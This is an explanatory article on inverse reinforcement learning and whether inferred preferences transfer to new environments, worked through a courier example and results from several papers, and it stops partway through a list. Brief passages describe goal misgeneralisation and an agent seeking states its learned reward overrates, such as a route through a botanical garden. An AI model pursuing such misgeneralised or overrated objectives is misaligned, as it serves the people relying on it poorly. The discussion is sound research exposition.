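# Whether preferences inferred from demonstrations generalise to new situations

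## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and what it means for them to generalise

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. A program observes a person's actions and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for that person. The program can then use the rule to plan, including in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán in 1964. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

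Inferring preferences from behaviour is attractive because people often find it easier to do something well than to write down what doing it well involves. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient, gives the example of a self-driving car. Without inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the car's designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign.

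Different preferences can lead to the same behaviour, so a program may infer preferences that explain everything it has observed and still be wrong about what the person would want in a new situation. The question of whether inferred preferences generalise is about when these errors occur and how serious they are.

### The courier's problem

Suppose a courier drives parcels from a depot to a customer across town, either along the river or through an industrial estate. The state is the van's location and the time. The actions are the turnings available at each junction. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, if the courier turns onto the river road at nine, the van might reach the customer by twenty past with probability 0.9, and later if the bridge is up.

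A policy is a rule that gives the courier's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action. A demonstration is a recorded stretch of behaviour, such as one trip. The reward function scores what happens during the trip. It might subtract a little for every minute on the road, or add a little for every minute beside the water. Using a reward function assumes that it can represent a person's preferences, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to earlier work on natural preferences that it cannot represent.

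The value of an action is the total reward the courier can expect from taking it and choosing well for the rest of the trip. Value therefore depends on the dynamics as well as on the reward function. For a courier who dislikes delay, the river road has a high value in a town where its traffic flows and a low value in a town where it jams. Most of the difficulty with generalisation arises because behaviour depends on value, while the agent is trying to infer the reward function.

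### Planning run backwards

Planning computes a policy from a reward function and the dynamics. IRL does the reverse, starting from the policy, or recorded samples of it, and looking for the reward functions under which that behaviour would have made sense. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour.

The simplest behavioural model is that the person always acts optimally, which is where Ng and Russell began. It is brittle. If the courier takes one wrong turning, the program must throw out "values speed" altogether. Many later methods assume instead that the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing better actions more often but not always. In the form that Skalse and Abate give, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to exp(β × value of *a*), or in full:

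P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

Q(a) is the value of the action, and the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. The formula depends only on the product of β and the values, so behaviour alone cannot show whether someone cares twice as much about the outcome or is twice as careful in choosing.

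Given a behavioural model, the agent infers the reward function using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the person's actual choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this method applies to more than demonstrations. Pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off is also a choice, and so is evidence about the reward, provided the agent knows what the person was choosing between. In a demonstration, the options aren't listed, so the agent has to assume them and may be wrong. For example, if roadworks had closed the estate road all month, the courier's trips along the river would not be evidence of which route the courier prefers.

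Comparisons avoid that problem, since the person sees two options and picks one. They also ask less skill of the person, who only has to recognise the better route and need not drive it. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and found its early use in ranking sports teams. If *r* is the score of each option, the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* is:

P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

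This is the Boltzmann-rational rule with two options and β set to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so routes that score 5 and 3 lead to the same choices as routes that score 2 and 0.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula when people judge a language model's answers. They assume that each answer has a fixed true score, that each judge adds a personal bias, and that the difference between a judge's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a different formula. So the Bradley-Terry model, like Boltzmann rationality, relies on an assumption about how people err that could be false.

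Sun and colleagues also note that a public league table of chatbots had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate each model's score directly. When developers train a reward model (a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers), each answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate each answer's score separately, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text, which means it is already generalising before anyone uses it in a new setting.

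### A policy, a reward function or a goal

There are three different things an agent may end up with after learning from people, and they fail in different ways.

An agent learning from demonstrations may copy the person's policy. The standard method is behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to predict the person's action from each recorded state. An agent that clones the courier learns to turn towards the river at the depot, but does not represent the courier's reason for doing so.

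A system may infer a reward function, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and then plan with it. This function explicitly represents the reason for the driver's turns, so engineers can use it to score routes that nobody has driven and examine the results.

Training may instead build a goal into the agent's network. A network that learned to act by trial and error can reliably pursue a goal without containing a separate rule that states it. Engineers have to infer the goal from the network's behaviour or internals. It may differ from the intended goal despite having matched it throughout training, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

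Ng and Russell preferred the reward function to the policy because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). There is better evidence that the reward function is succinct than that it carries over to new conditions.

The Google Maps study shows why a reward function can be more compact than a policy. It inferred travellers' route preferences on a road network of 200 million states, each one a stretch of road. How much a traveller likes a stretch of road does not depend on the destination, so with S stretches and A possible turnings, a table of rewards needs on the order of S × A entries. A policy table needs separate entries for every destination, on the order of S² × A. Because the rewards don't depend on the destination, the system can also plan trips to new destinations without further learning, which is a modest kind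 of transfer. Worldwide, its driving routes exactly matched the traveller's own in 49.6% of cases, against 42.8% for a hand-designed scoring rule.

There is some experimental support for the idea that learned rewards carry over to new situations. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested several learning methods on small diagnostic tasks. Behavioural cloning often came close to the best possible result, but did about as badly as random action on two tasks with a large range of states, including sorting lists of random numbers. They guess that methods which learn rewards lean towards goal-directed behaviour, and that this helps in states the learner has never met.

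Still, Ng and Russell's claim about transfer holds only for the *true* reward function, and the inferred one is just some function that fits the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate prove that the remaining ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the agent learned but can do harm in a new one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) are more careful than Ng and Russell in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that a cloned policy stays tied to its training dynamics, while a reward can "in principle" transfer.

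### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent learned from and those it acts in. The term covers at least four kinds of change, and a method that handles one may fail on another.

The agent may meet states that the demonstrations did not include. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches someone keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person's rule is to keep liquids away from things that water would damage, but a robot that has only seen laptops may learn to avoid only laptops, and so carry the cup too close to a different electronic device. In a task from *DERAIL*, the demonstrator starts at the top of a small tree and always heads for the best end point, which is on the right. The learner starts on the left branch, from which it can reach only two other end points. It cannot learn which of those two is better from any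 number of perfect demonstrations, though it could from a single comparison between them.

The dynamics may change while the states stay familiar. Villin and colleagues mention robotics laboratories that vary the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles. A common case is the move from a simulator, where demonstrations are easy to collect, to the physical world. Copying the demonstrated actions works least well when the dynamics change, because the right action depends on its effects. For example, a push that slides a light box across a table may not move a heavy one.

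Sometimes the demonstrator changes while the town stays the same. The courier takes a second job and starts to care about finishing early, or a colleague with different preferences takes over the round. The demonstrator may also leave. An agent that did well by following the demonstrator may never have learned the purpose of the demonstrator's actions, and its performance before the demonstrator left would not reveal this.

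The agent itself causes the last kind of shift. An agent that maximises an estimated reward seeks out the states with the highest estimated reward, including states that the estimate overrates. Suppose the agent has learned that greenery beside the road is good. The courier never drove through the botanical garden, so no demonstration shows whether that is acceptable, and a planner searching every possible route may rank one through the garden first. The estimate can also be too low. Freire and colleagues describe a program that learns from human comparisons of its own attempts. If it reaches an excellent state it has never seen, its estimate there is arbitrary and probably lower than for some decent state it knows well. Training then steers it away from the excellent state, so the comparisons that would have corrected the estimate never take place.

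### Regret, and why accuracy is a poor guide to it

A natural measure of generalisation is what the mistake costs the person. Regret is how much true reward is lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. For an agent that infers a reward function and plans with it under new dynamics, it comes to:

regret = (true value of the best policy there) − (true value of the policy that is best by the inferred reward)

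Both terms use the person's real reward function and the new dynamics. Villin and colleagues take the largest such loss over all the environments where the agent might have to work. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the same difference and also allow new constraints, such as a budget the agent must not exceed.

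Regret is hard to measure because it requires the true reward function, which nobody has. Researchers usually report accuracy on held-out data instead. They set aside some of the demonstrations or comparisons, fit the reward function to the rest, and check how well it predicts the part they set aside. The Google Maps match rate is an example. It measures how often the system chose the traveller's route, but not how much a traveller would lose by taking a route that did not match.

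A reward function can be accurate on held-out data and still lead to high regret, because those data come from the same source as the training data. They test the reward function only in the kinds of situations the person encountered, while regret depends on how good it is in the situations the agent will encounter.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimising a language model for it. They trained ten reward models on versions of one dataset, flipping a different share of the human labels in each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect estimates of it, and compared each estimate's accuracy with the share of the attainable improvement a language model gained by optimising for that estimate. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the language model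 drew several answers and kept the one with the highest score. It fell to 0.61 under reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself and optimises more strongly for the estimate. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different shares of the attainable improvement.

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors differ in their effects. In a simplified mathematical model of training, a wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never gives makes almost no difference. A score that is too low for a mediocre but likely answer can help, because it stops training from stalling at that answer. When they weighted errors by the harm they do, the resulting measures usually predicted final performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could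 still be weak. The result about unlikely answers holds only for training that starts from an existing policy and runs for a limited time. A planner that searches every route from scratch has no starting policy to make some routes unlikely, so it considers a route through the botanical garden as readily as any other.

### Fifty trips along the river

In the home town, the river road is both faster and more scenic than the estate road, and the courier always takes it. An agent considers two reward functions, "values speed" and "values scenery". Each assigns a value of 2 to the river road and 0 to the estate road. With β at 1, each gives a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.88, that the courier takes the river road.

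The agent watches fifty trips, all by the river. After each one it multiplies the probabilities of "values speed" and "values scenery" by the same 0.88, so after fifty trips the odds between them are unchanged. A courier with no preference would take the river road half the time, and the fifty trips favour either reward function over that hypothesis by about two trillion to one. The demonstrations therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that the courier likes something about the river road, but they contain no information about whether it is the speed or the scenery. Holding back ten of the trips as a test would not help, since both reward functions would predict those trips equally well. A larger β would not help either, because it improves the fit of both by the same amount.

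Now the agent takes over deliveries in a second town, where the river road is just as pretty but slow, and the estate road is fast.

| Reward function | Home town: value of river road / estate road | Chance of river road | Second town: value of river road / estate road | Chance of river road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values speed | 2 / 0 | 0.88 | 0 / 2 | 0.12 |
| Values scenery | 2 / 0 | 0.88 | 2 / 0 | 0.88 |

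If the courier values speed but the agent has inferred a preference for scenery, the agent drives by the river and its regret is 2 on every trip, the maximum possible. The opposite mistake produces the same regret. An agent that copied the courier's policy would also drive by the river, and would be right if the courier values scenery. Inferring a reward is therefore no safer than copying when the inferred reward is wrong.

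Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle this remaining ambiguity. Some pick any reward function that fits, some guard against the worst one that fits, and some average over all of them. None of these reliably avoids regret here. Picking one gives a regret of either 0 or 2. Guarding against the worst means tossing a coin between the roads, which gives an expected regret of 1 whichever preference the courier has. Averaging at even odds makes the two roads look equally good, and the expected regret is again 1.

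Real couriers' preferences are harder to infer than this one's. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) used thousands of routes taken by Amazon delivery drivers. They note that expert drivers often depart from the fastest or shortest route because of parking, narrow streets or the location of petrol stations. An agent that considers only speed and scenery would be misspecified for such drivers, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true, and it would divide its confidence between two wrong answers.

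If the true preference is among the candidates, a few observations from the new situation are enough to resolve the ambiguity, as long as someone knows to look for it. The courier's fifty trips at home did not shift the odds between speed and scenery at all, but one trip in the second town would shift them by a factor of 0.88/0.12, a little over seven, and three trips that agreed would shift them by a factor of about four hundred.

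## A reward inferred in one environment and used in another

However many of the courier's trips at home the agent watched, it could not tell whether the courier preferred speed or scenery. That example had only two candidate preferences, and the general problem is worse. In the best case, the demonstrator follows the behavioural model exactly, and the agent knows the model and watches long enough to learn the probability of every action in every state. The demonstrator's preferences stay fixed and only the dynamics change. Even then, the agent usually cannot work out the reward function.

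Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a policy does not fully determine the reward function behind it. With n states and k actions, a reward function that scores every action in every state consists of n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed behaviour. Choices reflect an action's value, and behaviour in one environment does not show how much of that value is immediate reward and how much comes later.

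Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well. They prove that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy determines the reward function up to two transformations: potential shaping and redistribution among next states.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in time. The formula needs a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

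R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else. The courier gets an extra 9 for driving onto the bridge and loses 10 for driving off it one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 9, so the two cancel and no route becomes better or worse. Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the dynamics.

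So shaping is harmless under new dynamics if the agent keeps a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, and if the discount factor stays the same, but either condition can fail.

Skalse and Abate show what happens when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from s0 to s2 directly or through s1. If the reward for the step from s0 to s1 rises by 0.9·X and the reward for the step from s1 to s2 falls by X, the changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, the route through s1 gains 0.01·X, which is 10 points if X is 1,000. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't limit X, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

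The other condition fails in any program that stores its values in a table with one number per state and action, and no entry for the next state. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a table mixes the shaping with the old dynamics. If turning right led onto the bridge during learning, the table may assign the extra 9 to turning right. In a town where turning right leads to a car park, the agent still counts the 9 but never loses the 10 that used to cancel it.

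### Redistribution among next states

The other transformation moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose action a leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability, and action b is worth 4. Any pair of rewards for reaching s1 and s2 that averages 5 makes action a worth 5. Now suppose the dynamics change so that action a always leads to s1.

| Reward for reaching s1 / s2 | Worth of a at even odds | Worth of a when it always leads to s1 | Better action after the change |
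|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 5 | 10 | a |
| 5 / 5 | 5 | 5 | a |
| 0 / 10 | 5 | 0 | b |

Before the change, a perfectly rational demonstrator picks a under all three reward functions. A Boltzmann-rational one with β at 1 picks a with probability 0.73 under all three, so the demonstrator's occasional mistakes don't help distinguish them either. After the change, if the true reward is (0, 10) and the agent has inferred (10, 0), it keeps choosing a and gets 0 when b would have given it 4. If the agent makes the opposite mistake, it chooses b and gets 4 when a would have given it 10.

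Demonstrations do not constrain the rewards for outcomes that never occur. If action a could not lead to state s3 in the old environment, the agent may have inferred any reward for reaching it.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which an inferred preference can be the reverse of the true one once the environment changes. An agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves one square straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, and 1 for a straight move left and −2 for a diagonal one. Under both, the average reward is 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go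 up or down, so demonstrations on this grid can't show which one the agent has. If the floor dries and every move goes straight, the agent should go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

### How much one environment can guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones even in a single state, the demonstrator's behaviour is compatible with reward functions that have different best policies in the new environment. They also measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. Among the reward functions compatible with any given behaviour, some pairs have a distance of 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The same holds for a change of discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on which state it reaches next.

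The worked example shows why a tiny change can, surprisingly, be as bad as a large one. Suppose action a leads to s1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Under rewards (0, 10), the value of a falls from 5 to 4.9, which still beats b. For b to become the better choice, the rewards have to be something like (−46, 56), which average 5 at even odds but 3.98 after the change. A small change in dynamics therefore does damage only if the agent treats extreme reward functions as possible. Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of rewards, and their distance measure ignores scale.

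Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a weaker guarantee in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward function comes from a bounded set, and they accept some loss of reward. Under these conditions, a reward function inferred from one demonstrator carries over to dynamics close enough to the original, with a bound on the loss that grows as the dynamics become more different. This is reassuring for a robot whose joints have worn a little, but it doesn't help the courier's agent, because the jams on the second town's river road change the dynamics too much.

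### Watching in two environments

A second environment can supply the missing information. If the agent also sees the demonstrator act where a leads to s1 with probability 0.8, then a is worth 8 under (10, 0), 5 under (5, 5) and 2 under (0, 10). A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would pick a with probability 0.98, 0.73 or 0.12 respectively, so a few dozen choices would be enough to distinguish the three rewards.

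Cao and colleagues proved a formal version of this. If two demonstrators share a reward function but face sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together identify the reward function up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. A difference in how they discount the future can also be enough. The theorems assume demonstrators who closely resemble the Boltzmann-rational one but also value some variety in their own actions.

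The theorem covers reward functions that depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. It applies to the example if the 10 is a reward for being in s1 rather than for moving into it. When the reward can also depend on the next state, two environments may be far too few. An action that could lead to any of ten states has ten unknown rewards, and each environment gives only one average of them.

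"Sufficiently different" has a precise meaning here. Write T for the transition probabilities and γ for the discount factor in one environment, and T̃ and γ̃ for those in the other. The pair is good enough if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)·w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a)·w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is the same in all states. The left side is a change to the reward function that would leave no trace in one environment, and the right side is a change that would leave no trace in the other. If some change (other than a constant) fits both descriptions, then neither demonstrator's behaviour can rule it out.

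That condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test on a matrix built from both sets of dynamics. The matrix has two columns for each of the n states, and the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1 (the rank is the number of linearly independent columns). A computer can check this before anyone collects a demonstration.

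Rolland and colleagues also found a common situation in which no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function. Some parts of the state, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market, change regardless of what the agent does. A courier who simply enjoys rain will never reveal it through a choice of route, since no route brings rain, and this remains true even if the weather differs from one town to the next. Not knowing about this taste is harmless as long as nobody controls the weather. Rolland and colleagues accordingly give a further condition under which a reward function that fits two demonstrators still produces the best policy in a given third environment, whether or not the reward function is identifiable.

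### How different is different enough

The rank test is pass-or-fail, and it assumes that the agent knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, a pass can be worthless. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case with two states, 0 and 1, in which the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for every step spent in state 1. In one environment, both actions lead to state 0 with probability 0.75, so the demonstrator's choices have no effect. The other environment is nearly as uninformative, because the probability of reaching state 0 is 0.25 for every choice except one, where it is very slightly higher. That slight difference is enough to pass the rank test.

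Suppose the agent infers the exact opposite of the truth, a penalty of 1 for every step in state 1. This penalty fits the behaviour perfectly in one environment and almost perfectly in the other, so a realistic number of demonstrations would not reveal the error. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, it keeps trying to leave. The loss is about 4.8, on a scale where one step in state 1 is worth 1.

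The remedy is to measure how different two environments are. Each demonstrator narrows the reward function down to something like a line in the space of all reward functions, and sampling error gives the line some thickness. Two thick lines that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small patch. If they are almost parallel, they overlap in a long sliver, and the ends of the sliver can be far from the truth. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with the second principal angle, θ, which generalises the angle between two lines to spaces of more dimensions. (The first principal angle is always zero, because of the added constant.) They prove that

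worst regret under any dynamics ≤ ε / (c · sin²(θ/2))

where ε is how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal according to the inferred reward function, and c depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a small grid with wind. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The inferred reward function was then tested under a south wind, and again in still air with the controls switched round. A stronger wind made the demonstrators' environments differ more, and transfer improved, as the theorem predicts. Even on this small grid, the experiment used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator. The theory requires even more, because under the usual model of noisy choice the constant in the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the demonstrator plans.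 This is a worst-case requirement, and they leave open how far it could be reduced.

The bound also gets worse as the demonstrator becomes more consistent. The method estimates how much better one action is than another from how often the demonstrator picks the worse one, so it cannot measure the difference if the demonstrator never does. The guarantees therefore depend heavily on the behavioural model describing these mistakes correctly.

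### Settling the ambiguity by assumption

Often the agent can learn from only one environment. Its designer can then remove the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward function, and the inferred reward transfers to other environments if the assumption is true.

Fu and colleagues assumed that the reward depends on the current state alone. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains two things against each other. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the program's own, and the program learns to act so that the classifier cannot tell. The classifier's score for a step has a fixed form:

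f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping, so h can account for any shaping and leave g as a reward function without it. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant when the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state.

In their transfer experiments, a program learned a reward function in one simulated environment, then trained from scratch on it in another with very different dynamics. State-only reward functions produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that did not account for reward shaping failed. A method that copied the demonstrator's policy did equally well when the environment stayed the same, but much worse when the dynamics changed. These early and influential results supported learning rewards, but the test conditions were favourable. The demonstrators were programs trained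 on a known reward function, so the experimenters knew that their model of the demonstrators' behaviour was about right.

A real courier may hate right turns, but a state-only reward function cannot express this because it is a preference about actions. Restricting the reward to states would not solve the problem in the example of s1 and s2 either. Identifying a state-only reward function from one environment requires the available actions to differ enough in where they lead, and in that example neither a nor b makes s1 more likely than s2.

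Economists and statisticians often use a different assumption, called an anchor, which fixes the reward of one action in every state. Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, so an anchor is exactly enough to determine the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) assume an anchor and work with demonstrations from an old environment and records from a new one. The records show which states followed which actions, but not the rewards.

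One approach is to estimate the reward function from the demonstrations, then plan with it in the new environment. But the estimate never fits perfectly, and planning with it also optimises for the misfit, as if that were part of what the demonstrator wanted. Hao and colleagues instead solve for the reward and the new plan together. Their minimax method solves for values that satisfy the equations of both environments, testing them against functions chosen to show where those equations fail most. They prove that solving jointly cancels the main effect of the misfit. Errors remain from having too little data about how the old environment behaves.

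The joint method was tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments, using "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations and 25,000 from the new environment, it cut the mean squared error in the estimated value of states from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, since even large errors in value can leave the choice of treatment unchanged. The method does not resolve the ambiguity in the inferred reward. If the anchor misstates how bad it is to leave a very sick patient untreated, the joint method will carry that mistake into the new environment, as a sequential method would.

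### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

If an engineer can rearrange the environment, it makes sense to ask for demonstrations where they will be most informative. Villin and colleagues give a method, with guarantees, for choosing those environments. The learner has a fixed list of possible dynamics, such as a hundred maze layouts, and can ask for a demonstration under any of them.

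1. In a warm-up phase, it asks for demonstrations under each of the dynamics in turn, and fits a reward function to all of them.
2. For each of the dynamics on the list, it calculates how much the best behaviour there would change if the inferred reward function changed slightly in each possible direction. A direction that would change behaviour a lot is one that a demonstration there would reveal.
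3. It compares this with what the demonstrations so far have already revealed, and picks the dynamics that would tell it most about the directions it knows least.
4. It asks for a demonstration there, fits the reward function again, and returns to step 2.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the regret under any of the listed dynamics is at most the information still to be gained there multiplied by a term for sampling error. The rule works because this bound on regret is largest where there is the most left to learn.

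From this they derive a bound on the error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds roughly halves the bound. The rate does not depend on how many dynamics are on the list, though the length of the warm-up does. Taking the dynamics in turn has a weaker guarantee, because if only one maze in 100 is informative, the learner uses 99 of every 100 demonstrations on the others.

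In the maze experiment, a learner that actively chose which maze to see demonstrated needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case regret that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. This result came from a version with no warm-up, which the theorem does not cover. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the ordinary squares were all equally good.

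Villin and colleagues ran a test on randomly generated environments that bears directly on whether rewards transfer better than policies. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method under 1,000 new dynamics. The training environments either all differed from one another by about the same amount ("uniform") or were a mixture of near-duplicates and outliers ("mixed").

| Method | Worst regret × 100, uniform | Worst regret × 100, mixed |
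|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying, many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copying, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward function and planning with it did worse than behavioural cloning. It did better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. In the uniform case, most of that gain came from the variety of environments, since behavioural cloning across many of them did nearly as well, and actively choosing environments was little better than taking them in turn. The choice of environment mattered much more in the mixed case.

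The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The agent must know in advance which features of a situation the demonstrator cares about, and the reward must be a weighted sum of them. These requirements were not restrictive in the experiments, because every combination of state and action had its own feature, but that is feasible only in small environments. A robot using camera images would have to learn its features, and could learn misleading ones. The agent must also know the demonstrator's temperature, which is 1/β. If it assumes the wrong temperature, or the demonstrator errs in some other way, the bound gains an extra term that grows with the mismatch.

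For dynamics that are not on the list, there is another term that does not shrink with more demonstrations. It measures how much the best behaviour under those dynamics depends on parts of the reward function that none of the listed dynamics can reveal. For example, if the same room is locked in every maze on the list, the demonstrator will never show what the room is worth, and an agent that later finds it unlocked will have to guess its value.

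## A demonstrator who makes systematic mistakes

A learner can use several environments to identify a reward function only if it knows how the demonstrator errs. The usual behavioural model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people err at random, and less often when an error would lose them more reward. But people also repeat the same mistake even when it loses them a lot of reward.

Suppose someone wants to lose weight but takes a slice of cake at the canteen on nine days out of ten. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would do this if cake were worth 2.2 points more than no cake, since exp(2.2) / (exp(2.2) + 1) is about 0.9. An agent using that model concludes that the person prefers cake, and becomes more confident as the pattern continues. If it then takes over the person's grocery shopping, it buys cake, even though the person wants to lose weight.

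The agent needs a better model of the person's mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the agent cannot work out both what the person wants and how they go wrong from their behaviour alone.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it covers all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The person's policy π is what the planner produces from the reward function:

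π = p(R)

The agent has to infer the planner p and the reward function R from the person's policy π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up yet, so it could learn nothing more by watching.

Even then, every reward function fits. Take any R, and let the planner be a rule that ignores R and always returns π. Then p(R) = π, which completes the proof. Until the agent assumes something about the planner, behaviour puts no constraint on the reward function. Here are five pairs that all predict exactly the same lunches:

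| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the dieter |
|---|---|---|
| Gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand | Health matters more than cake | Wants to diet and keeps slipping |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Makes the worst choice every time |
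| Indifferent: does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| The first planner, aiming at the opposite of the reward it receives | The first reward function with its sign reversed | Wants bad health and aims, clumsily, at good health |

A friend of the dieter would pick the first pair without hesitation, but the lunches give no reason to.

Hedging does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy an agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, the agent that tossed a coin between the courier's two roads had an expected regret of 1 out of a possible 2.

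### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Most of those pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to escape the result above. Such a preference is usually enough to escape results of this kind, which are known as no-free-lunch theorems. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose a simple one.

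They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

1. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any pair that fits into the policy. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A programmer who has the policy can build the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs from it with very little extra code. The greedy planner is a loop that checks each action and keeps the best. Its reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches.
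3. These three pairs are therefore almost as short as a pair that fits can be.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few symbols, so the sensible pair and its exact opposite are about equally long.
5. The sensible pair is probably longer than the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent ones, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. The policy does not contain that information.

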